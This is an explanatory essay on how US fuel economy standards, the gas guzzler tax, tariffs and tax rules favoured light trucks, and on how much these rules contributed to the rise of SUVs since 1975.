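The estimates probably differ partly because the market changed. When gasoline is cheap, buyers drift towards larger vehicles and companies have to work harder to hold their averages up. In Jacobsen's model, gasoline at $3.50 a gallon would have cut the shadow price to zero for Ford's cars and General Motors' trucks and by more than half for the other fleets. But it is odd that companies would accept costs of several hundred dollars per car when they could get the flexible-fuel credit for a fraction of that. Either they had already reached the cap on that credit, or the markups partly reflect something other than CAFE. The low estimate is still a poor guide to the late 1990s, when the label was probably worth at least several hundred dollars to a constrained company.

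### The gas guzzler tax

The truck label also saves manufacturers a known amount on less efficient vehicles, because it exempts them from the gas guzzler tax. Congress enacted this federal tax on new cars with poor fuel economy in 1978 and exempted light trucks from the start to spare farmers and businesses. Since 1991 the tax has run from $1,000 for a car just below 22.5 mpg to $7,700 for one below 12.5 mpg. Congress has never adjusted it for inflation. The tax would not apply to the 24 mpg crossover under either label. On a family vehicle that gets 20 mpg, the manufacturer would owe $1,700 if it were classified as a car and nothing if it were classified as a truck.

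The tax raises only about $200 million a year, mostly from expensive, low-volume cars, but revenue is a poor measure of its effect. *The Taxation of Fuel Economy* (Sallee 2010) compares the vehicles on sale in 1984, when the tax began at about 19 mpg, with those on sale in 2004. By 2004, cars below 22.5 mpg had all but disappeared, and light trucks that got 20 to 22.5 mpg had replaced almost all of them. One explanation, as Sallee notes, is that companies kept selling heavy vehicles to people who would pay for them and avoided the tax by making them trucks. The CAFE standards gave companies a reason to do the same thing, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tax.

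The evidence that manufacturers paid attention to the tax is much better, because the tax rises in steps. The tax on a car rated at 14.5 mpg is $4,500, and at 14.4 mpg it is $5,400. Over 150,000 miles, that tenth of a mile per gallon saves about 72 gallons, so the manufacturer avoids more than $12 in tax for each gallon saved. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) used the official rating of every car subject to the tax to look for bunching, an unusual concentration of products just on the favourable side of a legal threshold.

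Each step has its threshold at .5, so without manipulation about as many ratings should end in .4 as in .5. Between 1991 and 2009, 99 models had ratings ending in .4 and 150 had ratings ending in .5. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Popular models were more likely to be on the cheaper side, which makes sense if each adjustment has a fixed cost that a company can spread over its sales. The main exceptions were very expensive cars with terrible fuel economy, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

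Sallee and Slemrod then repeated the analysis on vehicles that were not subject to the tax. Cars efficient enough to escape it showed no bunching at .5, and neither did light trucks with the same fuel economy as the taxed cars. If a quirk of engineering or of the test procedure had caused the bunching among taxed cars, the trucks should have shown it too.

Engineers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon late in development with lighter parts, different tyres, low-friction lubricants or a panel that smooths airflow under the car. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear directly to fourth at certain speeds, reportedly to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits to disable the feature. The steps in the tax since 1991 are worth between $300 and $1,300 per car, and manufacturers evidently adjust designs for sums of that size. The values in the table are in the same range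 or above it, except for the low flexible-fuel estimate.

The car-truck boundary is a much larger step than any of these, and a company usually cannot cross it with a minor change such as a different lubricant. Other countries have had similar boundaries. Sallee and Slemrod recount that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

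### Exhaust limits, tariffs and tax deductions

Other federal laws have favoured trucks, though each defines them differently. Under the "Tier 1" exhaust standards, which EPA phased in from 1994, a new car could emit 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile during its first 50,000 miles, while the heaviest class of light truck could emit 1.1 grams. The lightest trucks had the same limit as cars, so mainly large pickups and SUVs benefited. EPA's next standards, "Tier 2", ended the advantage between 2004 and 2009 by holding cars and light trucks to the same average of 0.07 grams.

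The tariff on trucks is older than CAFE. In December 1963 President Lyndon Johnson imposed a 25 per cent duty on imported trucks in retaliation for European barriers to American chicken, and this "chicken tax" has outlasted the dispute by decades. During the SUV's rise the duty on imported passenger cars was 2.5 per cent, so the truck label was a burden for importers, though customs law was fairly lenient about which vehicles counted as trucks. In 1994 a federal appeals court decided that the two-door Nissan Pathfinder, an SUV built on a pickup's frame, was a passenger vehicle subject to the 2.5 per cent duty, although NHTSA counted the same kind of vehicle as a light truck.

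The import duty protected pickups, so it mainly helped Ford, General Motors and Chrysler. With less foreign competition, they could earn more on each pickup. A family crossover that raised the average fuel economy of a company's trucks left room to sell more pickups under the standard, so it was worth more to a company with a profitable pickup than to one without.

The tax deductions go to buyers, and manufacturers benefit through higher sales or prices. The tax code limits how quickly a business can write off a passenger car, but the limits do not cover a truck or van with a GVWR above 6,000 pounds. Cars are exempt only if they weigh more than 6,000 pounds empty, and hardly any do. In May 2003 Congress raised the amount a small business could deduct at once from $25,000 to $100,000, so a self-employed estate agent could write off the whole price of a $50,000 SUV in the first year. Congress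 cut the limit for SUVs back to $25,000 in October 2004. The 2017 tax law let businesses deduct the full price of most equipment immediately, including heavy SUVs. That provision began to phase out in 2023, and Congress restored it permanently in 2025.

NHTSA's off-highway test and the faster tax write-off for business buyers both use a 6,000-pound threshold. A manufacturer that raises a crossover's weight rating just above it can bring the vehicle closer to truck status under CAFE and offer business buyers the write-off.

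## How did SUVs take over the US market?

In model year 1975, four out of five new light vehicles were ordinary cars, and fewer than one in fifty was an SUV. By model year 2024, SUVs made up 60 per cent. Their share rose in all but ten of the years between, though some of the declines were large.

The best record of the change is the *Automotive Trends Report* (EPA, 2026), which counts vehicles produced for sale in the United States and separates SUVs classified as cars from those classified as light trucks. The sedan and wagon column includes coupes, hatchbacks and sports cars. The rows for 2004 and 2009 come from an earlier edition, which the Department of Energy reproduces.

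| Model year | Sedans and wagons | SUVs classed as cars | SUVs classed as trucks | Minivans and vans | Pickups | All light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 80.6% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| 1980 | 83.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| 1985 | 74.6% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 14.4% | 24.8% |
| 1990 | 69.8% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 29.6% |
| 1995 | 62.0% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 36.5% |
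| 2000 | 55.1% | 3.7% | 15.2% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| 2004 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 25.9% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 47.9% |
| 2009 | 60.5% | 6.5% | 18.4% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 33.0% |
| 2010 | 54.5% | 8.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 37.2% |
| 2011 | 47.8% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 42.2% |
| 2012 | 55.0% | 9.4% | 20.6% | 4.9% | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| 2014 | 49.2% | 10.1% | 23.9% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 40.7% |
| 2016 | 43.8% | 11.5% | 29.1% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 44.7% |
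| 2018 | 36.7% | 11.3% | 35.0% | 3.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| 2020 | 30.9% | 13.0% | 38.7% | 2.9% | 14.4% | 56.1% |
| 2022 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 43.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% | 63.1% |
| 2024 | 23.7% | 10.6% | 49.6% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 65.7% |

EPA applies today's definitions to every model year, so its truck shares do not match what manufacturers reported at the time. For model year 2004, EPA's truck share is 47.9 per cent, while NHTSA counted 53 per cent. Most of the difference is probably front-wheel-drive SUVs, which were classed as trucks then and are classed as cars now. Adding the SUVs that EPA counts as cars, 4.1 per cent of all vehicles that year, raises its truck share to 52.0 per cent.

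NHTSA's 2025 proposal gives light trucks' share of the market as 19.3 per cent in 1975 and 64.7 per cent now, but elsewhere it gives the current share as 68 per cent. According to a footnote, the 64.7 per cent comes from manufacturers' mid-year reports for model year 2024 and includes vehicles that run only on alternative fuels, nearly all of them electric. Without those vehicles the share is 67.9 per cent, which was evidently rounded to 68.

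Leaving out electric vehicles raises the truck share because most of them are legally cars. In model year 2024, 30 per cent of the SUVs classed as cars were battery-electric, compared with 4 per cent of the SUVs classed as trucks and 2 per cent of pickups. The 64.7 per cent figure is the right one to compare with the 1975 figure, which covers all vehicles.

### Station wagons, minivans and the Cherokee

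Station wagons peaked in 1976 at roughly one in ten vehicles sold, according to *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975*. They disappeared slowly. General Motors built its last full-size wagons, the Chevrolet Caprice and Buick Roadmaster, in Arlington, Texas, in 1996, then converted the factory to build trucks. It has made full-size SUVs there ever since.

Chrysler built the first minivans in 1983 and sold them as the Dodge Caravan and Plymouth Voyager. They had front-wheel drive and a low floor and, unlike many older vans, could fit in an ordinary garage. Vans of all kinds rose from 3.7 per cent of production in model year 1983 to 10.0 per cent in 1990, accounting for 6.3 of the 7.6 points that light trucks gained. The minivan was therefore the first passenger vehicle to move large numbers of families into the truck category. Its share peaked at 11.0 per cent in 1995 and has since fallen to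 2.0 per cent.

American Motors Corporation (AMC), the smallest of the established American carmakers, made the 1984 Jeep Cherokee. According to the Miami Herald, AMC called it the "SportWagon" internally and gave it a unibody, like a car, though it offered four-wheel drive and was sold as a utility vehicle. Many buyers were suburbanites who rarely left the pavement. The Herald calls it the first modern SUV, which is fair if that means a car-like body with room for a family. General Motors' S-10 Blazer and Ford's Bronco II, small SUVs released at about the same time, had two doors and were built on compact pickup frames.

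The Cherokee did not start a boom. SUVs classed as trucks had already climbed from 1.3 per cent of production in 1981 to 4.1 per cent in 1984, the Cherokee's first model year, and were at only 5.1 per cent in 1990.

### Keith Bradsher's account

Much of what people now repeat about the manufacturers' intentions comes from *High and Mighty* (2002) by Keith Bradsher, a former Detroit bureau chief of The New York Times. His coverage of SUVs won him a George Polk Award for journalism in 1997, according to Frontline's *Keith Bradsher*.

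Bradsher's book argues against SUVs, as its subtitle, *The World's Most Dangerous Vehicles and How They Got That Way*, makes clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buyers looking for safety are driving in the wrong lane* credited him with setting off the anti-SUV movement. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. According to Indie Auto's *High and Mighty* (2013), the journalist Gregg Easterbrook thought it a "masterpiece", while Brock Yates of the enthusiast magazine Car and Driver placed it at the "edge of sanity". The book's dates and profit figures are easier to trust than its portraits of executives and buyers.

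Bradsher charges that AMC promoted four-wheel drive although its engineers and executives knew it had "little value for urban buyers". Bunk, which quotes the passage, adds that AMC persuaded the government to treat Jeeps as light trucks under CAFE. Claremont Review of Books' *Giants Roam the Earth* dates the lobbying to the early 1970s, but Congress did not create CAFE until 1975 and NHTSA did not write its categories until 1977, so the two accounts cannot both be quite right. The early lobbying presumably concerned other federal rules, such as exhaust limits, and set a precedent for fuel economy.

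The Claremont reviewer found the classification reasonable for its time, because SUVs then sat on pickup frames, and thought the book showed incompetence in Washington more than villainy in Detroit. The 1984 Cherokee weakens this defence of the classification a little, because it still counted as a truck even though it no longer had a pickup's frame.

### The Explorer and the large SUVs

Ford began selling the Explorer in 1990. It had designed the vehicle in the late 1980s on a very small budget by bolting a roomy, car-like cabin to the underbody of its Ranger pickup, according to the summary of a New York Times article in the catalogue of IRE (2025), an association of investigative journalists. The Explorer replaced the Bronco II and, unlike it, came with four doors. Ford sold more than 400,000 Explorers in 2000.

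The SUV boom began in the 1990s. The market share of SUVs classed as trucks tripled from 5.1 per cent in 1990 to 15.2 per cent in 2000, and reached 25.9 per cent in 2004. Pickups peaked at 18.9 per cent in 1994 and minivans had stopped growing by the mid-1990s, so from then on SUVs accounted for all the growth in light trucks.

Manufacturers then introduced larger SUVs. Ford launched the Expedition in 1996 and the Lincoln Navigator, a luxury version, in 1997. Cadillac followed with the Escalade in 1998, and Ford added the Excursion in 1999. The San Francisco Chronicle (2000) reported that the Explorer got around 21 mpg, the Expedition around 17 and the Excursion about 12. The Excursion was heavy enough to be exempt from the fuel economy standards, so it is probably also missing from EPA's shares for those years.

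Ford made $12,000 in profit on each Expedition SUV and $15,000 on each Navigator, according to The Week's *The king of the road*, while a typical car made a few hundred dollars. Bradsher wrote that carmakers in the 1990s grew rich on a scale not seen since the 1960s, and that the money reached shareholders, executives and factory workers.

Bradsher also described the advice Detroit was getting about its customers. Clotaire Rapaille, a market researcher who worked for several carmakers, believed SUVs appealed to people's most primitive instincts. Bradsher thought the Dodge Durango came closer than any other model to Rapaille's view of life as "nasty, brutish". These ideas were one consultant's theory, and other evidence would be needed to show how much carmakers relied on them when designing SUVs.

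### The first crossovers

While Detroit automakers were building larger SUVs on pickup frames, Japanese companies were building small ones from car parts. Toyota brought the RAV4 to the United States in 1996, and Honda brought the CR-V, which it had developed from the Civic, in 1997. Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, followed in 1998 with the RX 300, which was closely related to its mid-sized sedan. Ford had its own small crossover, the Escape, by 2000.

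EPA's figures do not show how fast crossovers grew, because the law does not distinguish them from SUVs on truck frames. SUVs classed as cars, which are largely two-wheel-drive crossovers, grew from 1.5 per cent of new vehicles in 1995 to 10.0 per cent in 2011, and their share has hardly changed since.

### The reversal between 2004 and 2012

The truck share fell from 47.9 per cent in model year 2004 to 33.0 per cent in 2009, and it did not pass its 2004 level until 2018. The steepest drop came in 2009, when total production fell from 13.9 million vehicles to 9.3 million. Manufacturers dropped some of the largest models, with Ford ending the Excursion in 2005 and General Motors closing its Hummer brand in 2010.

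The recovery was also uneven. The truck share jumped to 42.2 per cent in 2011 and fell back to 35.6 per cent in 2012. The Department of Energy thinks the jump was probably because the 2011 tsunami in Japan left Japanese manufacturers short of their popular cars. NHTSA describes the years before its 2010 and 2012 rules as having no clear trend, although the truck share fell by about a quarter in eight years.

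SUVs made up 30.0 per cent of production in both 2004 and 2012, though their share fell to 24.9 per cent in 2009 and jumped to 35.5 per cent in 2011. Between 2004 and 2012, SUVs classed as trucks lost 5.3 points of production share, and SUVs now classed as cars gained the same amount. Pickups lost 5.8 points, and sedans and wagons gained 7.0.

A similar reversal had happened a generation earlier, also when gasoline was expensive. Sedans and wagons rose from 77.8 per cent of production in 1979 to 83.5 per cent in 1980, a higher share than in 1975. SUVs classed as trucks fell by more than half between 1979 and 1981, though from a tiny base.

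### The end of the American family sedan

After 2012 the truck share rose almost every year. By 2024 sedans and wagons had lost 31.3 points of market share, while SUVs classed as trucks had gained 29.0, pickups had recovered 4.0, and SUVs classed as cars had gained only 1.2. The shift went furthest among lighter SUVs, whose legal class is most open to choice. Among SUVs in EPA's weight classes up to 4,000 pounds (empty vehicle weight plus 300 pounds), 77 per cent qualified as trucks in model year 2024, the highest share since at least 2000.

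American companies then stopped making most of their sedans:

- Fiat Chrysler ended the Dodge Dart and Chrysler 200 in 2016.
- Ford announced in April 2018 that it would not replace its sedans in North America. It planned to keep only the Mustang and a crossover version of the Focus, and soon dropped the second of these. It built its last Fusion, a mid-sized sedan, in 2020.
- General Motors announced in November 2018 that it would stop making several cars, including the Chevrolet Cruze and Impala. It kept the Chevrolet Malibu until late 2024.
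- Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, ended the Chrysler 300 and the old Dodge Charger in 2023.

Sedans and wagons had already fallen from 55.0 per cent of production to 36.7 per cent by model year 2018, when hardly any of the decisions to drop sedans had taken effect, so the companies were leaving a shrinking market. The share fell by another 13 points in the next six years. The companies' departure may have sped up the decline, since a loyal Ford buyer who wanted a new sedan could no longer get one.

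Most foreign companies kept making sedans. In model year 2024, sedans and wagons were 53.0 per cent of Nissan's production, 46.0 per cent of Honda's and 42.9 per cent of BMW's, compared with 1.1 per cent at Stellantis and 4.4 per cent at Ford, which had little left in the category but the Mustang. Mazda was an exception among foreign companies, with SUVs classed as trucks making up 90 per cent of its vehicles.

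The Toyota Camry was the only sedan among the ten best-selling vehicles in the US in the first half of 2025, according to Ford's *Best-Selling U.S. Nameplates* (2025). It came eighth, with 155,330 sales. Two SUVs, the RAV4 and CR-V, came third and fourth, behind two full-size pickups. Ford's list counts every SUV as a truck, including the Tesla Model Y, although most of the SUVs Tesla makes are legally cars. Industry figures of this kind show a larger truck share than figures based on the fuel economy rules.

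EPA's preliminary figure for the truck share in model year 2025 is 65.3 per cent, slightly below the year before. It is based on estimates that manufacturers supply months before the vehicles go on sale, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The preliminary figures for model year 2016 implied that the truck share had dropped to 37.8 per cent, but the final share was 44.7 per cent.

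## How much of the rise did the rules cause?

Light trucks rose from 19.3 per cent of new vehicles in model year 1975 to 65.7 per cent in 2024. The fuel economy rules' contribution to that rise is the difference between the 2024 share and the share trucks would have reached if cars and trucks had faced one common standard. If trucks would have reached 50 per cent, the rules added about 16 percentage points, a third of the rise. If they would have reached 60 per cent, the rules added about 6.

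Nobody can observe how the vehicle market would have developed without the rules. The standards took effect in 1978 for cars and 1979 for light trucks, and they covered the whole country and every large manufacturer, so there is no unaffected group to compare. The second oil shock arrived at the same time and pushed buyers and manufacturers towards smaller cars regardless of the law. After 1985 the car standard hardly changed for a quarter of a century, so researchers have little variation to study.

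The rules could have had a large effect on the official truck share and a much smaller one on what people drive. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, for example, was classified as a truck, so it raised the truck share without putting anyone in a larger vehicle. Under a common standard, Chrysler would have had little reason to classify it that way.

The popular claim that the rules led to the rise of the SUV doesn't specify how much of the rise they caused. In *Two Billion Cars*, quoted in Giberson's *Congress Didn't Intend to Create Suvs*, Daniel Sperling and Deborah Gordon write that the 1975 standards "set the stage" for the later surge in SUVs. That is hard to dispute, since the truck standard was looser and manufacturers used it, but it would be true whether the rules caused a tenth of the surge or most of it.

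### Godek's estimate

The best-known estimate is from Godek (1997), who attributed about half of the increase in the light-truck share between 1975 and 1995 to CAFE in *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"*. By his count the share had roughly doubled to 40 per cent, so his estimate implies that it would have been about 30 per cent without CAFE. He used an ARMA model, a kind of regression for yearly data that allows a shock in one year to carry over into the next.

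Godek argues that the car standard made cars lighter, so buyers who wanted a heavy vehicle, partly for safety, bought trucks instead. He treats this as a case of "offsetting behavior", the economist Sam Peltzman's term for people undoing part of a regulation's effect by changing what they do. According to *Unsafe at Any Speed?*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the paper, large cars fell from nearly 70 per cent of production in 1980 to less than 50 per cent in 1995. Small cars gained a little at first, then fell to just above 10 per cent. The buyers who left large cars had mostly gone to trucks.

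Vehicle weights fit this account. In 1975 the average American-built car weighed 4,380 pounds and the average American-built light truck 4,227, so a buyer who wanted a heavy vehicle had no reason to prefer a truck. By 1983 the average car had lost 1,070 pounds and the average truck only 250, which left the truck 667 pounds heavier. Both faced the same gasoline prices, but the fuel economy standard for trucks was much less demanding.

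The two kinds of vehicle differed in other ways, though. A pickup that has to carry a load is harder to lighten than an oversized sedan, and many sedans of 1975 were heavier than they needed to be. Some critics of CAFE have also been inconsistent. They credit high gasoline prices, not the standards, with nearly all the fuel economy gains up to 1983, but blame the standards for the lighter cars. If gasoline prices made the cars shrink, they also led the disappointed buyers to choose trucks, and CAFE's part in the shift is smaller than Godek thought.

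His estimate also has a timing problem. By EPA's count, the truck share rose 5.5 points between 1975 and 1985, while the car standard went from nothing to 27.5 mpg. The share rose another 11.7 points between 1985 and 1995, though the standard was no higher in 1995 than in 1985. A defender of Godek can reply that new models take years to develop, and that an unchanged standard becomes more of a constraint as gasoline gets cheaper and buyers want bigger cars. Both replies are reasonable, but the second means the effect needed both the standard and cheap gasoline, which makes it impossible to say how much of the growth each caused. About twenty yearly observations, most of them trending in one direction, cannot settle how much the standard contributed.

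### Was the label worth enough?

Another way to test Godek's figure of one half is to ask how strongly buyers would have had to respond to lower truck prices. If trucks made up 40 per cent of sales instead of the 30 per cent they would have had without the rules, manufacturers sold 67 trucks for every 100 cars instead of 43, an increase of 56 per cent. In the late 1990s, the truck label was worth about $380 per vehicle to a constrained company judging by the penalty, or about $2,060 judging by Jacobsen's estimate from dealers' markups. The average new car cost about $20,000, so if companies passed the whole value on to buyers, trucks were 2 to 10 per cent cheaper than they would otherwise have been.

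The hidden subsidy could account for half the rise only if its value was near the top of the range. At the low end, each 1 per cent off the price of trucks would have had to raise their sales relative to cars by about a quarter, and buyers are not that sensitive to price. At the high end, each 1 per cent would have had to raise relative sales by between 4 and 5 per cent, which is a lot but conceivable for vehicles as similar as a station wagon and a minivan.

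This calculation leaves out any effect that did not work through prices. A company can also respond to the car standard by putting its engineers and advertising into trucks and not updating its large cars. Henderson reports in *The Economics of Fuel Economy Standards* that General Motors announced in April 1984 that it would extend production of small cars until October or November because its large cars were selling unusually well. This would have made little sense without CAFE, under which General Motors needed the small cars to balance the large ones. A popular truck hurt its averages much less.

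If buyers do move in this way, tightening the car standard alone can backfire. Suppose 60 per cent of new vehicles are cars averaging 27.5 mpg and the rest are trucks averaging 20.7, for a combined 24.3 mpg. If raising the cars to 28.5 mpg makes them more expensive or less pleasant, and about one car buyer in ten switches to a truck as a result, the combined average stays at 24.3 mpg. If more switch, new vehicles burn more fuel per mile than they did under the looser standard.

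### The review that Congress ordered

In its legislation for fiscal year 2001, Congress asked for an independent study of CAFE, including how it distinguished cars from trucks. The expert committee that carried it out thought CAFE had quite possibly helped move buyers into trucks, but found no convincing evidence that it was a major cause of the shift. Two members dissented, but only over how many traffic deaths lighter cars had caused.

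The committee concluded, from a comparison of wagon and SUV sales, that the trend towards trucks would probably have happened without CAFE, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Between model years 1988 and 2000, mid-sized SUVs rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent of sales and large SUVs from 0.5 to 5.5 per cent, while mid-sized station wagons fell from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent and large ones from 0.5 per cent to nothing. SUVs gained more than 13 percentage points and wagons lost one, so SUVs were doing more than replacing wagons. Manufacturers that CAFE did not constrain also dropped wagons, including the wagon versions of the Toyota Camry and Honda Accord.

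The starting year favours this conclusion. Wagons peaked at about a tenth of the market in 1976, and most of their decline was over by 1988. By then vans, largely minivans, had gained more than 6 percentage points of market share in seven years. A comparison that started in 1976 and included minivans would have allowed for a larger effect from the rules. The committee's point about SUVs would still hold, because they went on to take a far larger share than wagons ever had.

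Estimates for the twentieth century therefore range from half the rise to a contribution too small to demonstrate, and economists have not narrowed that range much since. Small (2017), in *The Elusive Effects of CAFE Standards*, writes that after decades of work economists do not agree even on how much fuel the standards save. Researchers must make assumptions about what drivers expect gasoline to cost, how much they value fuel economy, how manufacturers respond and what happens to used cars. To estimate the truck share under a common standard for cars and light trucks, they must also make an assumption about which vehicles companies would have designed.

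### Gasoline prices

Gasoline prices are the strongest rival explanation for the short-run movements. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, points out that cars rose from 55 per cent of production in 2002 to 67 per cent in 2009, when gasoline was expensive, and that trucks gained when it was cheap. In EPA's data, the truck share fell by 15 percentage points between model years 2004 and 2009, while the car standard stayed at 27.5 mpg. That five-year change was larger than the one Godek attributed to CAFE over twenty years. The recession made the drop larger, but the truck share had also fallen when gasoline became expensive around 1980.

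Gasoline prices explain the long trend much less well. After inflation, gasoline cost roughly as much in 2024 as in 2004, but the truck share was 18 points higher. The share also began its latest climb after model year 2012, when gasoline still cost well over $3 a gallon, and it kept climbing through the price spike of 2022. A shortage of computer chips may explain part of the increase during the spike, since manufacturers put the chips they had into their most profitable models.

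CAFE probably encouraged larger vehicles by helping to make driving cheaper, regardless of the line between cars and trucks. Adjusted for inflation, gasoline and oil cost a motorist about 13.6 cents a mile in 1975 and 5.5 cents in 1999. The price of gasoline fell by only 18 per cent between those years, so most of the saving came from more efficient vehicles, which CAFE helped to bring about. A family could move from a sedan to an SUV in 1999 and still spend less on fuel per mile than motorists had in 1975. A common standard for cars and trucks would have had the same effect.

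### Space, profit and fear

Many people liked minivans and SUVs because they had room for children and luggage, could tow a trailer and gave the driver a good view of the road. In the 1990s manufacturers added the leather seats and quiet interiors of expensive cars. Demographic change may explain some of the growth in sales, since the baby boomers were raising families when the minivan arrived. But the average American household has shrunk since 1975, so the need for seats cannot explain why truck sales kept growing after the boomers' children left home. Rising incomes made large vehicles easier to afford, though they would also have let people buy larger sedans.

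The behaviour of Toyota and Honda is better evidence about demand. They gained nothing under CAFE in the 1990s from having vehicles classified as trucks, yet they brought the first small crossovers to the United States. They had developed these for buyers who wanted a recreational vehicle, and built them because people bought them.

For Detroit, profit was an even stronger reason. In the mid to late 1990s the average light truck earned three to four times as much as the average sedan, and Ford, General Motors and Chrysler together made a record $93 billion between 1994 and 1999. Part of this profit came from weak foreign competition in large trucks, which the import tariff helped to preserve. Godek suspected that Congress also let the truck standard stay lenient because foreign competition was weak, so a stricter standard would have protected few American jobs. If he was right, the loose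 standard and the high margins have a common cause, and their effects will be hard to separate in yearly sales data.

The Expedition shows roughly how much Ford's profit on large SUVs depended on their classification as trucks. Ford earned about $12,000 on each Expedition, which got around 17 mpg. At the late-1990s shadow prices, the effect of each sale on Ford's truck average cost the company between $330 and $1,800. If the Expedition had been classified as a passenger car, the effect on Ford's car average would have cost between about $700 and $3,900, and the gas guzzler tax would have added $3,000. Even in the worst case, Ford would have kept about $7,000 per vehicle, compared with a few hundred dollars for a typical car.

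However, the shadow price would have risen as Ford built more Expeditions, making each one more expensive to offset than the last. Hundreds of thousands of 17 mpg vehicles would have pulled Ford's car average far below 27.5 mpg. Ford would still have wanted to build the Expedition under a car standard, but it could not have built nearly as many without expensive changes to its other cars or to the Expedition itself.

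Some people bought large vehicles to protect themselves from other people's large vehicles. The Cato Institute's *Truth about Light Trucks* reports Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash statistics for model years 1990 to 1995. When a pickup or SUV hit the side of a car, the car's occupants were 25 times as likely to die as the truck's. When the striking vehicle was another car, they were 6 times as likely to die as its occupants. Someone who had seen these figures might well have bought an SUV, although small SUVs had a higher rate of rollover deaths than cars.

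This fear of other people's trucks amplifies whatever started the shift. Suppose the rules lead 8 buyers in every 100 to choose a truck instead of a car, and every 10 extra trucks on the road frighten 2 more buyers into getting one. The first 8 bring in 1.6 more, those bring in another 0.3, and the total settles at 10. An economist could correctly attribute the last 2 to either fear or the rules, so estimates that divide the rise among causes in shares adding up to 100 per cent deserve some suspicion.

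### SUVs in other countries

SUVs also sold very well in places without the American legal distinction between cars and trucks, which suggests that the distinction was not essential to their rise. By the mid-2020s they were about half of new cars in Europe and China, and more than half in Australia. Gasoline costs far more in Europe than in the United States, so the European figures also suggest that cheap fuel was not necessary.

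Europe and China also had their own rules. European carmakers started with a voluntary target. According to *The impact of standards and fuel prices on vehicle fuel efficiency* (2006), they promised in the late 1990s that the average new passenger car would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008 or 2009, or about 39 mpg for a gasoline car. Europe counts SUVs as passenger cars, so a manufacturer could not avoid the target by raising a car's body. Later, binding limits in both Europe and China allowed heavier cars to burn more fuel. An SUV usually weighs more than a hatchback with the same engine, so these limits also made it somewhat easier for manufacturers to sell SUVs, although they did not allow extra fuel use for ground clearance or a folding third row.

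Australia is a better test because it had no binding efficiency standard until 2025, so no Australian fuel economy rule caused its SUV boom. American rules may have contributed, since Australians buy models that manufacturers design for several markets, and the United States is among the largest and most profitable of these. But this influence is indirect, and it is hard to believe that it led more than half of Australian buyers to choose vehicles they would not otherwise have wanted.

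The comparison suggests that the US rule can explain only the ways in which the American market differs from Europe's. SUVs became common in the United States a decade or more earlier, and they are larger there. US manufacturers also all but stopped making wagons, while European companies, whose wagons and SUVs face the same schedule of targets, still sell a good many. The US rule may therefore have done more to hasten the SUV's rise and shape the kind of SUV Americans got than to determine whether they would eventually want one. Cheap gasoline and wide roads would also have favoured large SUVs, so the rule does not fully explain even these differences.

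### NHTSA on the station wagon

NHTSA, which runs the programme, now takes a stronger view. In December 2025 it wrote that separate standards for cars and trucks had led manufacturers to reshape the market, for example by "almost eliminating the production of station wagons" in favour of minivans and crossovers. It reasoned that the extra cargo space made wagons heavier and less efficient than other cars, so they lowered the average fuel economy of a manufacturer's cars. Minivans did the same job but only had to meet the easier truck standard.

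The most plausible causal claim about CAFE is that it helped minivans replace station wagons. The two were close substitutes, the standard treated them very differently, and wagon sales declined as the car standard rose. Manufacturers saw the connection at the time. Henderson reports that in the mid-1980s General Motors considered producing its large station wagon as a light truck instead of a car, which would have improved the company's fuel economy averages without changing the wagon or its buyers.

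But even if the rules had moved every wagon buyer in the wagon's peak year into a light truck, that would account for only 10 points of the 46-point rise in the truck share. The rest came from people who left sedans and coupes, and NHTSA's example does not cover them.

NHTSA also had an interest in blaming the old rules. It was proposing to lower the standards and to move most crossovers into the car category, and both changes are easier to defend if the existing system had distorted the market. The criticism came from a new administration and concerned standards set under earlier ones, so it lacks the extra credence that an agency ordinarily deserves when it admits its own mistake. In the final rule of September 2026, NHTSA went further, saying that regulatory distortions induced design decisions that have not "aligned with market demand and the needs of American families".

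It is difficult to accept that the rules created the SUV itself. Year after year, families paid thousands of dollars more than these vehicles cost to build, though sedans were available in the same showrooms. Even NHTSA's 2025 proposal treats the taste for tall vehicles as coming first and the rules as affecting how manufacturers served it. The criticism is much fairer of particular features, such as a running clearance just over the legal minimum or a third row that hardly anyone sits in.

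### Two versions of the same SUV

The influence of the rules is easiest to see by comparing two versions of the same model. Since NHTSA's reclassification in 2009, the all-wheel-drive version of many crossovers has counted as a truck and the two-wheel-drive version as a car. Both offer the same space, height and view of the road, so a growing taste for SUVs should have raised sales of both.

Nearly all the growth in SUVs' share of production between model years 2011 and 2024 came from SUVs classed as trucks, which rose from 25.5 to 49.6 per cent of production. SUVs classed as cars rose only from 10.0 to 10.6 per cent. If SUVs had been split between the two categories in 2024 as they were in 2011, about 17 per cent of all vehicles would have been SUVs classed as cars, and the truck share would have been about 6 points lower. The same calculation from 2012, when the split was slightly different,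 gives 8 points. Either figure is a little over a quarter of the growth in the truck share since the starting year.

This is a generous estimate of how much manufacturers have steered buyers towards the version with the truck label since 2011. Buyers may have come to prefer all-wheel drive for their own reasons, in which case the true figure is lower and could be close to zero. But the implicit subsidy on all-wheel-drive versions gave manufacturers a reason to steer buyers, and NHTSA's claim about discontinued front-wheel-drive versions suggests that some did.

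The estimate leaves out buyers who chose an SUV because the rules made it cheaper or better, but who would have bought a sedan under a common standard. Godek tried to count these buyers for an earlier period. Counting them for the years since 2011 is harder because by then the standards also depended on vehicle size.

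## Did targets based on vehicle size make vehicles larger?

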